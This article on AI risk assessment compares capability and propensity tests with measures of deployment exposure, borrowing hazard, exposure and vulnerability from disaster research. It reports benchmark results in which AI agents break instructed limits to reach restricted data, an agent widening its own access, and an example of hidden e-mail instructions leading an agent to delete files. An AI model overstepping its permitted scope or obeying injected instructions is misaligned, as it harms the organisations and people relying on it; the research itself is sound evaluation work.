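# Measuring deployment exposure alongside model propensity in AI risk assessment

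## Capability, propensity and the question of exposure

AI risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Most of the measurements it uses describe what a model can do (its capability) and, increasingly, what it tends to do (its propensity). Deployment exposure covers the tools and permissions a model has where it is deployed, how many people use it, how often it runs, and which other systems depend on it. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether to measure exposure alongside propensity, and their disagreement is hard to follow without understanding a few terms that the field uses loosely.

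### Evaluations, models and agents

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety testing methods, says an AI evaluation needs a specific property or risk to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to draw conclusions from that evidence. A benchmark is a narrower tool, a standardised set of questions or tasks that produces a score, and one evaluation may use several. Safety evaluations tend to start with an account of what could go wrong. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model can write malicious code. An evaluator who starts from a threat would ask whether the model could use security flaws to seize computing power, copy itself to other machines and avoid detection, and would then look for ways to test that.

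An evaluation may test a model or a system. A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is what people use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) defines it as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Grey and Segerie also include the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words) and any databases the model can search. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI has run many different models.

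An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that software around the model, called a scaffold, combines e-mails, files and messages into a single input, then runs parts of the model's text reply as commands. An agent can use the same network as a chatbot, but its output has effects without a person in between.

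### Two measurements on the same tasks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities therefore push a model hard, with tools, scaffolds or extra training, because they want an upper bound on what it can do. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions. A model may be able to write an exploit, meaning code or a series of requests that takes advantage of a security flaw, and still never write one unless somebody asks.

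*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured both capability and propensity on one set of 30 security tasks. In each task, an agent acts as a hired security tester and has to recover a secret code from a web application. In one task, the agent gets the login of an ordinary help desk analyst. The code is in a ticket that this analyst cannot open, but anyone who finds a poorly protected internal address can use it to reassign the ticket and then read it.

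To measure capability, the evaluators permit any route and count how often the agent delivers the code. To measure propensity, they run the same task with a limit, in this case that the agent should avoid changing who owns a ticket. Caldwell and colleagues built every task so that the agent cannot get the code without breaking the limit, so every code delivered in these runs reveals a violation. An agent can also break the limit and still fail to get the code, so a second AI model checked the records of all remaining runs for forbidden actions. Across eight models, the two checks together found 558 violations, of which the delivered codes alone would have revealed only 227.

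Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the code in 81.1% of the unrestricted runs and stayed within the limit in 70.0% of the restricted ones. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 71.1% and 34.4%. Sonnet therefore overstepped its instructions about twice as often as Opus, although an evaluator who saw only the capability scores would consider Opus more worrying.

Low capability can also look like good behaviour. Trinity Large Thinking kept to the limit more often than any other model, in 86.7% of runs, but it could solve only 12.2% of the tasks when everything was allowed. Grey and Segerie warn of the same confusion with truthfulness, because a model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest or may simply know more.

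These are pilot figures, and the judging model flagged too many violations. A human expert who rechecked 100 runs upheld 36 of the 50 it had flagged and found none that it had missed. Correcting for this raises Opus's score to 77.4% and Sonnet's to 38.1%, so a large gap remains. The tasks also put as much pressure as possible on the agent, because it can finish only by breaking the rule. An agent with a legitimate route to the same goal would presumably break the rule less often. Caldwell and colleagues add that their scores describe a model together with the software that ran it, and that the same model could score differently under different controls.

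### Placing a propensity on a scale

ScopeBench yields a rate, and a rate depends on the mix of tasks behind it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a paper from February 2026, wanted a number that would carry over to tasks outside the test. They began with item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. Its usual formula for the chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

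P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and more ability always helps.

With a propensity, more does not always help. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. To choose well, a model's risk aversion has to lie inside a band, which in the paper's illustration runs from −3 to +1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accordingly gave each item a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and multiplied two curves together:

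P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

The factor A scales the result to reach 1 in the middle of the band, and the slope a is steeper for narrow bands so that the chance of success stays close to 50% at the limits. For the band above, with a starting slope of 1, an AI model at −1 is certain to succeed, one at +1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at +2 about 17%. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and leaves the ordinary exam formula, so capability is a special case of the same statistical model. To estimate an AI model's θ, the researchers give it many items with known bands, record its successes and failures, and find the value that makes this record most probable.

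The tests covered four dimensions: risk aversion, introversion versus extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. The colour preference is a toy example with no natural counterpart. The 1,412 multiple-choice items were deliberately easy, so that wrong answers would reflect bias rather than lack of ability. Another language model, GPT-4.1, used a written rubric to assign each item to a band.

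Twelve models then answered the items, once with no special instructions and again under system prompts that pushed them in steps from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and dimension, the measured position had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the push. One exception was an Nvidia model whose position on introversion shifted but bore little relation to the push (a correlation of 0.12). Models also differed when given no special instructions. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end.

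To test whether propensities help predict performance, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly. They first gave it ratings of the 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge that the question demands, then added propensity ratings. Half of the 360 questions could not be answered from the text supplied, so a model's tendency to answer anyway should affect its results. Adding propensities usually raised the classifier's average accuracy score by 0.02 or 0.03 from a little under 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

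They repeated the exercise on six existing tests that were not designed with propensities in mind, including the LSAT and the SAT. The gain was 0.019 on tests the classifier had not trained on, and ten of the twelve models showed it. It fell to 0.0015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the classifier had already trained on other questions from the same tests.

Propensity ratings add a little information that capability ratings lack, but it concerns whether models answer questions correctly, not whether they will cause harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks, but they leave that for later work.

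*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method with rubrics and test items for 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. The bands are still rough. A language model that rated the items without seeing the intended bands matched both limits exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one step on both in 83.2%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young have a deeper worry about the format. The items are short written scenarios with fixed options, while an agent built on the same model works from long, untidy inputs and has real tools. They doubt that the model's answers reveal much about such an agent, though they concede that the evidence is preliminary.

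In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) put 23 models into 11 simulated work settings and measured how much the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changed when they altered one feature of the setting. Such behaviour is so rare that the first versions of their tests typically produced no cases, and the researchers had to rework them until some appeared.

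### Capability thresholds and the dispute over exposure

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results require which safeguards for its most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers usually commit to adding security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold. Most frameworks are based on such thresholds, although Cohere's, for one, rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context.

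Part of the reason is probably that capability tests are the ones available to developers. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety calls them almost ubiquitous, though it considers the science of testing both capabilities and propensities immature. A low capability result is also convenient, because a developer who trusts it need not predict how the model will behave or who will use it. But Grey and Segerie point out that a test can confirm that a capability is present and cannot prove that it is absent, so it is unclear how far developers should trust a low result.

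Suppose a hospital uses the same model in two ways. One is a chat assistant without tools that answers staff questions. The other is an agent with write access to patient records that updates medication lists overnight. The developer tested the model once, before release, so it has the same score in both uses. If the model confuses two patients with similar names, the chat assistant gives staff a wrong answer, while the agent changes the wrong patient's medication list.

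The two differ in deployment exposure. The term borrows from disaster research, where exposure means the people and assets a hazard can strike. Deployment exposure has three parts. Access covers the tools a deployed model can reach and what it has permission to do with them. Use covers how many people interact with the model and how often it runs. Dependence covers the systems, especially critical ones, that would fail or go wrong if the model did.

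Few people object to limiting a model's access as a precaution. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, recommends restricting tool permissions so that an agent that departs from its users' intentions can do less damage. People disagree about whether an evaluator should measure access, use and dependence alongside a model's propensities or leave them to whoever deploys it.

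## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: from disaster research to AI

The practice of assessing exposure separately comes from research on natural disasters. Disaster researchers divide risk into the hazard, the people and things in its path (exposure), and how easily they are harmed (vulnerability). Several AI researchers have borrowed this division, but they do not all mean the same thing by "exposure", and some of their meanings conflict with the original.

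Two typhoons from 2013 show why disaster researchers consider exposure as well as hazard. Both reached category 5 in the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other. Lekima, with winds of about 240 kilometres an hour, met no people or property and did no damage. Haiyan affected 11 million people, caused more than 6,000 casualties and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to *Exposure*, a page on the UN's disaster risk website, PreventionWeb. Haiyan was also the stronger storm, with winds of 315 kilometres an hour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure, but Lekima would presumably have been deadly over a city.

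### Three terms and a flood

The UN General Assembly adopted the standard terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) in 2017. UNDRR's *Hazard* entry defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in places where hazards occur. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) recommends measuring it by counting the people or the types of assets in an area. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts.

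The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses the same terms with small differences. It limits hazards to physical events and trends, whether natural or human-induced, so its definition is narrower than UNDRR's, which includes "human activity". It also counts ecosystems, livelihoods and cultural assets among the things that can be exposed. It defines vulnerability as a "propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected". Here "propensity" describes those who may be harmed, whereas in AI evaluation it describes the model that may cause the harm.

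*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for IPCC authors, uses a flood as its example. The hazard is how often the river floods and how large the floods are. Exposure depends on the shape of the land and on what people have built there. Vulnerability depends on how well they designed and maintained those structures, and on whether they have an early warning system.

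Hazard can rise while risk falls. Suppose a river begins to flood every ten years instead of every twenty, while the town beside it moves most of its houses uphill and installs sirens. Floods are twice as frequent, but the expected damage may well have fallen. Reisinger and colleagues therefore tell IPCC authors not to write "flood risk" when a study covers only the frequency or size of floods. Authors who assume that exposure and vulnerability stay constant should say so, because that assumption can determine whether the estimated risk rises or falls.

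By the same rule, a model's rate of misbehaviour in a test describes at most a hazard. Assessing risk also requires identifying whom or what the behaviour could harm.

People can be exposed to a hazard without being very vulnerable to it. A family living on a flood plain is fully exposed to floods, but may come through one with little damage if their house is sturdy and built on stilts. PreventionWeb notes that the difference between exposure and vulnerability matters less for extreme hazards. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami endangered everyone in its path regardless of income or social class, and only timely evacuation, which reduces exposure, could have saved them.

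### Putting numbers on the terms

PreventionWeb has also published the relationship as a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Because the formula multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability rather than adding them, risk is zero when nobody and nothing is exposed, however violent the storm. The formula leaves much else unspecified, and the organisations that publish risk indices have made different choices about how to apply it.

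The WorldRiskIndex ranks 193 countries by their risk of disaster from extreme natural events. Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft's *WorldRiskReport 2026* (2026), from an alliance of German aid organisations, gives it as the geometric mean of two scores:

WorldRiskIndex = √(Exposure × Vulnerability)

Exposure here measures how far earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones, droughts and sea level rise affect a population. Vulnerability combines a society's susceptibility to damage, its ability to cope during and just after an event, and its longer-term adaptation. An invented country with an exposure of 40 and a vulnerability of 10 has an index of √(40 × 10), or 20. A second country with an exposure of 16 and a vulnerability of 25 also gets 20, so the index alone cannot show whether people live in dangerous places or in fragile conditions. Halving the first country's exposure would lower its index to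 about 14, a drop of 29%. The index is good for ranking countries, but a score of 20 does not mean twice the expected damage of a score of 10.

The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops with UN agencies and other partners, uses three scores from 0 to 10 and takes their geometric mean:

INFORM Risk = (Hazard and exposure × Vulnerability × Lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

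INFORM multiplies three scores and takes the cube root, so a country that scores 8, 4 and 2 has a risk of 4. It combines hazard and exposure into one score, and the WorldRiskIndex has no separate hazard score either. One practical reason is that counting the people exposed to floods requires a map of where the floods go, so the count already includes information about the hazard.

FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, wanted an amount of money. Its National Risk Index starts from an expected annual loss for each place and type of hazard:

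Expected annual loss = Exposure × Annual frequency × Historic loss ratio

Suppose a county has buildings worth $2 billion on a river's floodplain. The river floods once in twenty years on average, a frequency of 0.05 a year, and past floods have destroyed about 2% of the value in their path. The expected annual loss is $2 billion × 0.05 × 0.02, or $2 million. FEMA then multiplies this figure by a factor that rises with the community's social vulnerability and falls with its resilience. If the factor were 1.3, the county's risk value would be $2.6 million.

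This calculation literally multiplies its terms, which are measured in dollars, events per year and share of value, so the product is in dollars per year. The hazard appears as a frequency, and the loss ratio partly reflects vulnerability because it depends on how well buildings withstand water. The score may therefore count some vulnerability twice. A poor county with flimsy housing may already have a high loss ratio because of its past losses, and the adjustment for social vulnerability then raises its score again. This is reasonable if the adjustment is meant to capture other harms, such as lost wages, but not if it counts the weakness of the buildings again.

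In September 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Disaster Risk*, a review of this index. It found that FEMA had consulted experts, documented its methods and followed an established process for checking its calculations. But FEMA had not consistently used sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input or a method to see how much the result changes. In the invented county, a loss ratio of 4% instead of 2% would double the expected loss, and a user would want to know whether that changes the county's rank. GAO also found that FEMA had given emergency managers little help in applying the scores to decisions or combining them with its other risk tools. FEMA had no systematic way to collect their feedback either, so it did not know whether the index was useful for the planning it was meant to support.

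These are faults in how FEMA tests and explains the index, and GAO did not conclude that its three-factor structure was wrong. In November 2026, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria published *Why disaster risks are systemic and co-evolutionary*, which presents an article by an international group of risk researchers who raise a more basic objection. They argue that hazard, exposure and vulnerability keep changing one another, so an assessor who measures each separately can miss the connections that determine how a disaster unfolds.

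Dikes can make floods less frequent but also encourage people to build more property in the area they protect. Suppose a new dike halves the frequency of floods in the invented county, to 0.025 a year. Developers consider the land safe and build on it until the exposed property is worth $4 billion, which brings the expected loss back to $2 million a year. If a flood that overtops the dike is also deeper and destroys 4% of the value, the expected loss doubles to $4 million. An assessor who changed only the frequency would report that the dike had halved the risk. After major floods in 1993 and 1995, the Dutch authorities raised dikes but also moved some back, restored flood plains and dug bypass channels. IIASA cites this programme as a policy that treated hazard and exposure together.

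Alexandre Dunant, the article's lead author, adds that a product of the three terms is only as reliable as its least predictable part, and that this limit isn't visible in the final number. Dunant gives the example of a scientist in the 1970s, who could have predicted the broad outline of today's climate but would have struggled to predict where and how people would live. In climate research, then, exposure and vulnerability were harder to forecast than the physical hazard. Advocates of adding exposure to AI evaluations sometimes present it as the easy, countable part, and the experience of climate research suggests some caution about that.

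### How AI researchers took up the scheme

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) was an early application of the disaster-research framework to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that the study of existential risk had concentrated too much on hazards, such as a pandemic or a misaligned AI. They proposed also studying vulnerabilities, such as weaknesses in technology and social institutions, and exposures, the ways in which a hazard comes into contact with those weaknesses. On this view, several ordinary problems could combine where a society is vulnerable and lead to catastrophe without any single spectacular cause. Their classification widens the list of things worth protecting but does not measure any of them.

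*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability to AI. "Hazard" means how severe and how prevalent the source of danger is. The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula is not meant for numerical calculation. It is more like a reminder that risk can be reduced in several places. For example, the operator of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

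They also sorted AI safety research by the term it reduces. Alignment research, which tries to give models safe goals and habits, reduces the hazard. Monitoring, which detects misuse and unexpected behaviour, reduces exposure to the hazard. Robustness research, which helps models withstand attacks and unusual inputs, reduces vulnerability. Work on the wider organisation and society can reduce all three.

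In an extended version, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability by the ability to cope. They argue that if people lost control of a very powerful AI, this ability might be zero and the risk would have no limit. This vividly expresses that some losses are permanent. Taken literally, though, the division would make the risk from every such hazard infinite, however unlikely the hazard, so these risks could not be compared. Their warning about the multiplication sign should therefore apply to the division too.

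*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) borrows most directly from disaster research, using an earthquake to explain the three components of risk. The earthquake is the hazard, with its probability and magnitude. The people and buildings in the zone are exposed, and their vulnerability depends on building standards, response plans and temporary shelters. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so policy has to reduce exposure and vulnerability. With a technology, people can also reduce the hazard, for instance by taking a dangerous product off the market.

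Zanotti and colleagues then use the terms to explain why very different AI systems can all be high-risk:

- An AI system that manages road traffic is risky because of its hazard, since a malfunction can cause fatal accidents.
- A recommender system on a very large online platform may do little harm to any one person, but it is risky because of its exposure. European law puts platforms in this class at more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.
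- A robot in a school or a care home may be risky because of the vulnerability of the children or old people who use it, even if there are few of them and the robot is fairly harmless.

This is more useful than a single label because the three cases call for different remedies, and a regulator who knows only that each is "high-risk" would not know which to choose. In the traffic example, though, part of what Zanotti and colleagues call hazard is exposure. They write that the hazard is enough to make the system high-risk regardless of exposure and vulnerability, but a malfunction in traffic software is dangerous because the software controls signals on roads full of cars. The same software with the same faults would pose little danger on a closed test track.

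Dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is harder for general-purpose AI systems. For a system with one purpose in a controlled setting, an assessor may be able to list the malfunctions, the people affected and the circumstances that make them susceptible. For a general-purpose system such as a chatbot, each of these lists is open-ended. It was easy to foresee that somebody would trick a coding model into writing malware, but nobody could have attached a probability to it before the model was in wide use. The number of users was growing and their purposes were changing, so exposure was as hard to estimate as the hazard. Philosophers call this severe uncertainty. Dividing the risk into three parts does not remove it, but does show where knowledge is missing.

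In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) make a legal case for the scheme. They object that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies systems largely by field of use, so a fixed category can be too strict for one deployment and too lenient for another. They adapt the IPCC's model and add a fourth element, response, for measures that already counteract a risk.

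One example is an AI system that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards are the system's opacity and poor training data, which together can produce discrimination. Legal principles such as equality and the right of defence are exposed to these hazards. Ethnicity, poverty and lack of education can make some defendants more vulnerable. Responses include rules on governance and deployment. An assessor judges likelihood from the hazards and the responses. Severity depends on the intensity of the hazards, the importance of what is exposed and the vulnerability of those affected. The assessor weighs the resulting risk against the system's benefits.

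Response is a useful addition for AI, where safeguards change quickly and may differ considerably between deployments of the same model. Assessors also have to keep it separate from vulnerability. If a court requires a judge to review every score, an assessor could record this as a strong response or as low vulnerability, but should not count it as both.

By 2022, AI risk assessment frameworks commonly touched on hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but they did not show which factor was driving a result. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profit organisations, collected in November 2022. Most were questionnaires that relied on the assessor's judgement. None separated the factors explicitly, so the researchers sorted the frameworks' questions and recommendations themselves. All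 16 touched on vulnerability, and 15 touched on hazard and exposure. Only two considered whether a safeguard might leave risks behind or create new ones.

### Who is exposed to what

These works all use the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but they differ on where AI fits among them. Zanotti and colleagues treat AI as the source of danger and society as the exposed party. Xia and colleagues place hazards outside the AI system and vulnerabilities inside it. Ferrigno and colleagues treat legal principles as exposed in their court example, but elsewhere describe the AI system and its applications as the "exposed asset". Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the model as both dangerous and vulnerable, with alignment research reducing the danger and robustness research reducing the vulnerability.

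Naming the hazard first makes it easier to tell hazard, exposure and vulnerability apart. Suppose an AI agent reads a company's e-mail and can delete its files, and an attacker sends it a message containing hidden instructions. The message is the hazard, the agent is exposed because it reads mail from strangers, and its readiness to follow instructions in a message is its vulnerability. Once the agent follows the instructions and starts deleting files, its behaviour is the hazard, the files are exposed, and the lack of a backup makes the company vulnerable. Each description is correct for its own step, but an assessor who fills in one form for the whole sequence will be tempted to list the agent's readiness to follow instructions as both a hazard and a vulnerability.

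Writers similarly disagree about whether access counts as exposure. In disaster research, exposure is a property of whoever may be harmed, but in writing about deployed AI it often refers to what the model can access, as in "this agent has a lot of exposure". Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of a data leak falls between these two uses. They write that a company can lower the risk of an outside supplier leaking its data by limiting the supplier's access to rooms where sensitive data is stored, and they count this as reducing exposure.

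Access and exposure here describe the same relation. If an agent has access to patient records, the records are exposed to the agent. But the two terms lead people to count different things. Someone assessing access will list the agent's tools and permissions, while someone assessing exposure will count patients, including those who have never used or heard of the system. Counting users would leave these patients out, just as counting the users of software that scores defendants would include only court staff and not the defendants.

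A list of permissions is useful to engineers, who can read it from a configuration file and shorten it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Applying that principle requires a list of permissions rather than a count of affected people. The count is useful to a regulator or a hospital manager, who has to decide how much harm is tolerable, whom to warn and whether the burden falls on people who cannot easily bear it. Access also includes things that a list of exposed assets would leave out, such as an internet connection or a tool for running code, which are seldom damaged themselves but provide a route to other things.

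The broad term "deployment exposure" therefore does not correspond neatly to exposure in a disaster index:

- Access has no counterpart in FEMA's formula, because water needs nobody's permission to enter a house.
- The number of users resembles the number of people in a flood zone, although it leaves out people whom the model affects indirectly.
- The number of runs resembles the frequency of floods, which disaster researchers count with the hazard.
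- Dependence is partly exposure, since it identifies the systems that stand in the path of a failure, and partly vulnerability, since it concerns how badly they would fail.

The broad term "deployment exposure" is still useful because it covers the facts about a deployment that a test of the model leaves out. But an assessor who uses a figure for deployment exposure as the exposure term in a disaster risk formula cannot expect "hazard" and "vulnerability" to keep their meanings.

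The problem leads to double counting. Suppose an assessor scores hazard and exposure from 1 to 5 and multiplies them for the hospital that uses one model both as a chat assistant and as an overnight agent that updates medication lists. The chat assistant gets 2 for each, for a total of 4. The agent gets 4 for hazard because it can overwrite a medication list, and 4 for exposure because it has write access to patient records, for a total of 16. The agent's total is four times as high because the assessor counted its write access twice. If the assessor had used "hazard" only for how often the model confuses two patients, and this rate was the same in both uses, hazard would have been 2 for both and the totals would have been 4 and 8.

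Assessors can also count access twice when they use results from a propensity test. In the ScopeBench security tasks, every agent had a working web application to act on, so the violation rates are already conditional on that access. Multiplying such a rate by a further score for "has access to web applications" would count the access again. It makes more sense to use access to decide whether the rate applies to a deployment, and then to ask what a violation could damage there.

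Facts can also be left out. If the developer takes "exposure" to mean permissions and leaves the affected people to the deployer, while the deployer takes it to mean users and assumes the developer has dealt with the rest, nobody may have counted the patients. The assessor can prevent both problems by writing down which term each fact about a deployment belongs to and entering it there once.

### Other fields that use the word

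Several neighbouring fields define "exposure" in their own way, and AI reports cite all of these definitions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, makes exposure a component of vulnerability. It defines exposure as how far an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems.

| Field | What is exposed | To what | Usual measure |
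|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster research | People, buildings, ecosystems | Floods, storms and other hazards | People or value of assets in the area |
| AI deployment | Data, accounts, people, connected systems | The behaviour of a deployed model | Permissions, users, runs, dependent systems |
| MIT expert survey | An organisation's people, operations and assets | AI systems it uses or depends on | Expert judgement |
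| Labour economics | Occupations and tasks | Automation or assistance by AI | Share of tasks AI could do or speed up |
| Cybersecurity | Computers, accounts and data | Attackers | Reachable services, leaked passwords, faulty settings |
| Car safety | A vehicle and the people in and around it | Situations in which a fault would be dangerous | Frequency or share of driving time |

The labour-market meaning of exposure is the easiest to confuse with the others, because the press reports its results as lists of jobs "most exposed to AI". An economist who rates translators as highly exposed means that AI could do much of their work, or help them do it faster. The rating does not imply that using AI for translation is unsafe. It would also apply even if no translator used AI yet, whereas deployment exposure depends on systems that are actually running.

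The cybersecurity meaning of exposure is closer to the one needed for AI. Security engineers call a server exposed when an attacker can reach it, for example from the open internet, or when a careless setting reveals something that would help an attack. An AI agent that reads strangers' e-mail is exposed in this sense, while the files it can delete are exposed to the agent. A security team that reports "low exposure" may mean only that outsiders cannot easily get in, without having assessed what damage the agent itself could do.

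Car engineers use "exposure" in another sense that AI evaluators could learn from. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires engineers to rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Together, the three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, on a scale from A to D, with a further category for events that need only ordinary quality management.

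Suppose the steering could lock. On a motorway this might kill several people, the driver could do little about it, and motorway driving is common, so the event gets the highest rating on all three scales and the strictest requirements. A fault that matters only when the car is towing a trailer gets a lower exposure rating, because most cars seldom tow one. The exposure rating measures only how often the circumstances arise in which a fault would matter, not how often the steering locks or how many people own the car.

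Access, use and dependence do not capture how often a model encounters the situations in which it tends to fail. For a hospital agent that tends to confuse patients with similar names, that depends on how often it deals with two such patients. Even a strong tendency to confuse them would cause almost no harm in a small clinic where no two patients share a surname, whatever the agent's permissions. Assessors therefore have to find out how often the conditions of a propensity test occur where the model is deployed.

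### Whether a disposition can be a hazard

There are reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far in the comparison with floods, that a model's tendency to behave badly can be treated as a hazard, as a river can. In their IPCC guidance, Reisinger and colleagues generally use hazard, exposure and vulnerability to analyse only the impacts of climate change. They treat the risks of responses to climate change, such as relying on a technology that may fail or have side effects, differently because climate may play no direct part in them. This reason is specific to climate, so it does not rule out using the scheme for AI. But the IPCC is a weak precedent for analysing technology this way, since its own guidance mostly avoids doing so.

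UNDRR's definition of a hazard includes human activities, and people have long analysed industrial accidents in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The International Science Council (2020), working with UNDRR, classified 302 hazards, 53 of them technological.

UNDRR also separates a hazard from a hazardous event, which its *Hazardous event* (2017) defines as the hazard's manifestation in a particular place and period. A river that tends to flood is a hazard even in a dry summer, and the flood of a given week is a hazardous event. Similarly, a model's disposition to mix up patients would be the hazard, and a wrong entry on a Tuesday night would be the hazardous event. Flood hazards and model dispositions are both expressed as rates, such as floods per century or violations per hundred runs.

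Propensity fits the idea of a hazard less well when the tendency is neither good nor bad in itself. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* points out that natural events are hazards only if they could do harm. Reisinger and colleagues note that some IPCC scientists use a neutral term, "climatic impact driver", for a change such as heavier rainfall, which may ruin one farmer and help another. Many of the propensities that AI researchers measure, such as risk aversion, are also neutral. A propensity by itself is therefore closer to rainfall than to a flood, and it becomes a hazard once the evaluator states the task and the setting.

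A bigger difference is that people give an AI model both the occasion and the means to act. Meteorologists could measure Typhoon Lekima's winds of 240 kilometres an hour over empty ocean, but a model does nothing until someone runs it, and an agent cannot show a tendency to delete files in a system that offers no way to delete them. An assessor can measure a flood hazard first and count the houses afterwards, but an AI agent's measured hazard already depends on the tools the tester supplied, so its hazard and exposure cannot be measured fully separately.

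A chemical plant is a better comparison for AI than a river. Toxicity is a disposition, so chlorine is toxic whether or not it leaks. Hendrycks and Mazeika give hazardous materials in a chemical plant as an example of an inherent hazard, one that belongs to the system itself. The harm depends on how much chlorine the operator stores, which pipes carry it and who lives nearby, and the operator chose most of these. Toxicity is still worth measuring. Chemists measure it under standard conditions, and engineers then use the results to work out the risk at a particular plant.

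The comparison also makes IIASA's point about changing components easier to apply. When a model behaves well in its first months, the people who deploy it have reason to give it more permissions and check it less often, much as a new dike gives property developers reason to build behind it. Even if the model's tendencies have not changed, an assessment from the first month would then be out of date about its permissions and oversight. Some of the new permissions would also allow behaviour that earlier tests could not have revealed.

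Unlike chlorine in a pipe, an AI agent can act in ways that widen its own access. Hendrycks and Mazeika reserve the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, and they have in mind both attackers and future AI systems. Whether today's agents have intent is disputed, but an agent can widen its access without it. In ScopeBench's help desk task, an agent could reach a ticket that its login did not open, so it could obtain more access than people had meant to grant.

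## What a deployed model can reach and is allowed to do

An assessor describing a deployed model's access has to distinguish affordances from permissions, and both from capabilities. An affordance is a resource or channel through which the model can affect the world, such as an internet connection, an e-mail account or a tool for running code. A permission allows the model to use an affordance in a particular way, for example to read a database but not change it. A capability belongs to the model itself, so disconnecting the network does not change it.

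### Where capability ends and access begins

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do with any set of affordances, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it could do now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to use a web browser but has no access to one has an absolute capability to browse but no contextual one. Tests for dangerous capabilities provide evidence about absolute capabilities, but a hospital that deploys the model needs to know its contextual capabilities.

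Affordances can also make up for a missing skill. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could get the answer from an online calculator if it had a browser. They call this a reachable capability, meaning something a system can do with affordances it already has or could obtain from its current position.

An agent with a read-only database tool has the affordance and permission to read records, and it may well know how to change them. Whether it can change them depends on how the read-only limit is enforced. If the agent's database account has no write rights, the database rejects any attempt to change a record. If the only limit is a line in the system prompt, that limit is only as strong as the model's propensity to follow instructions.

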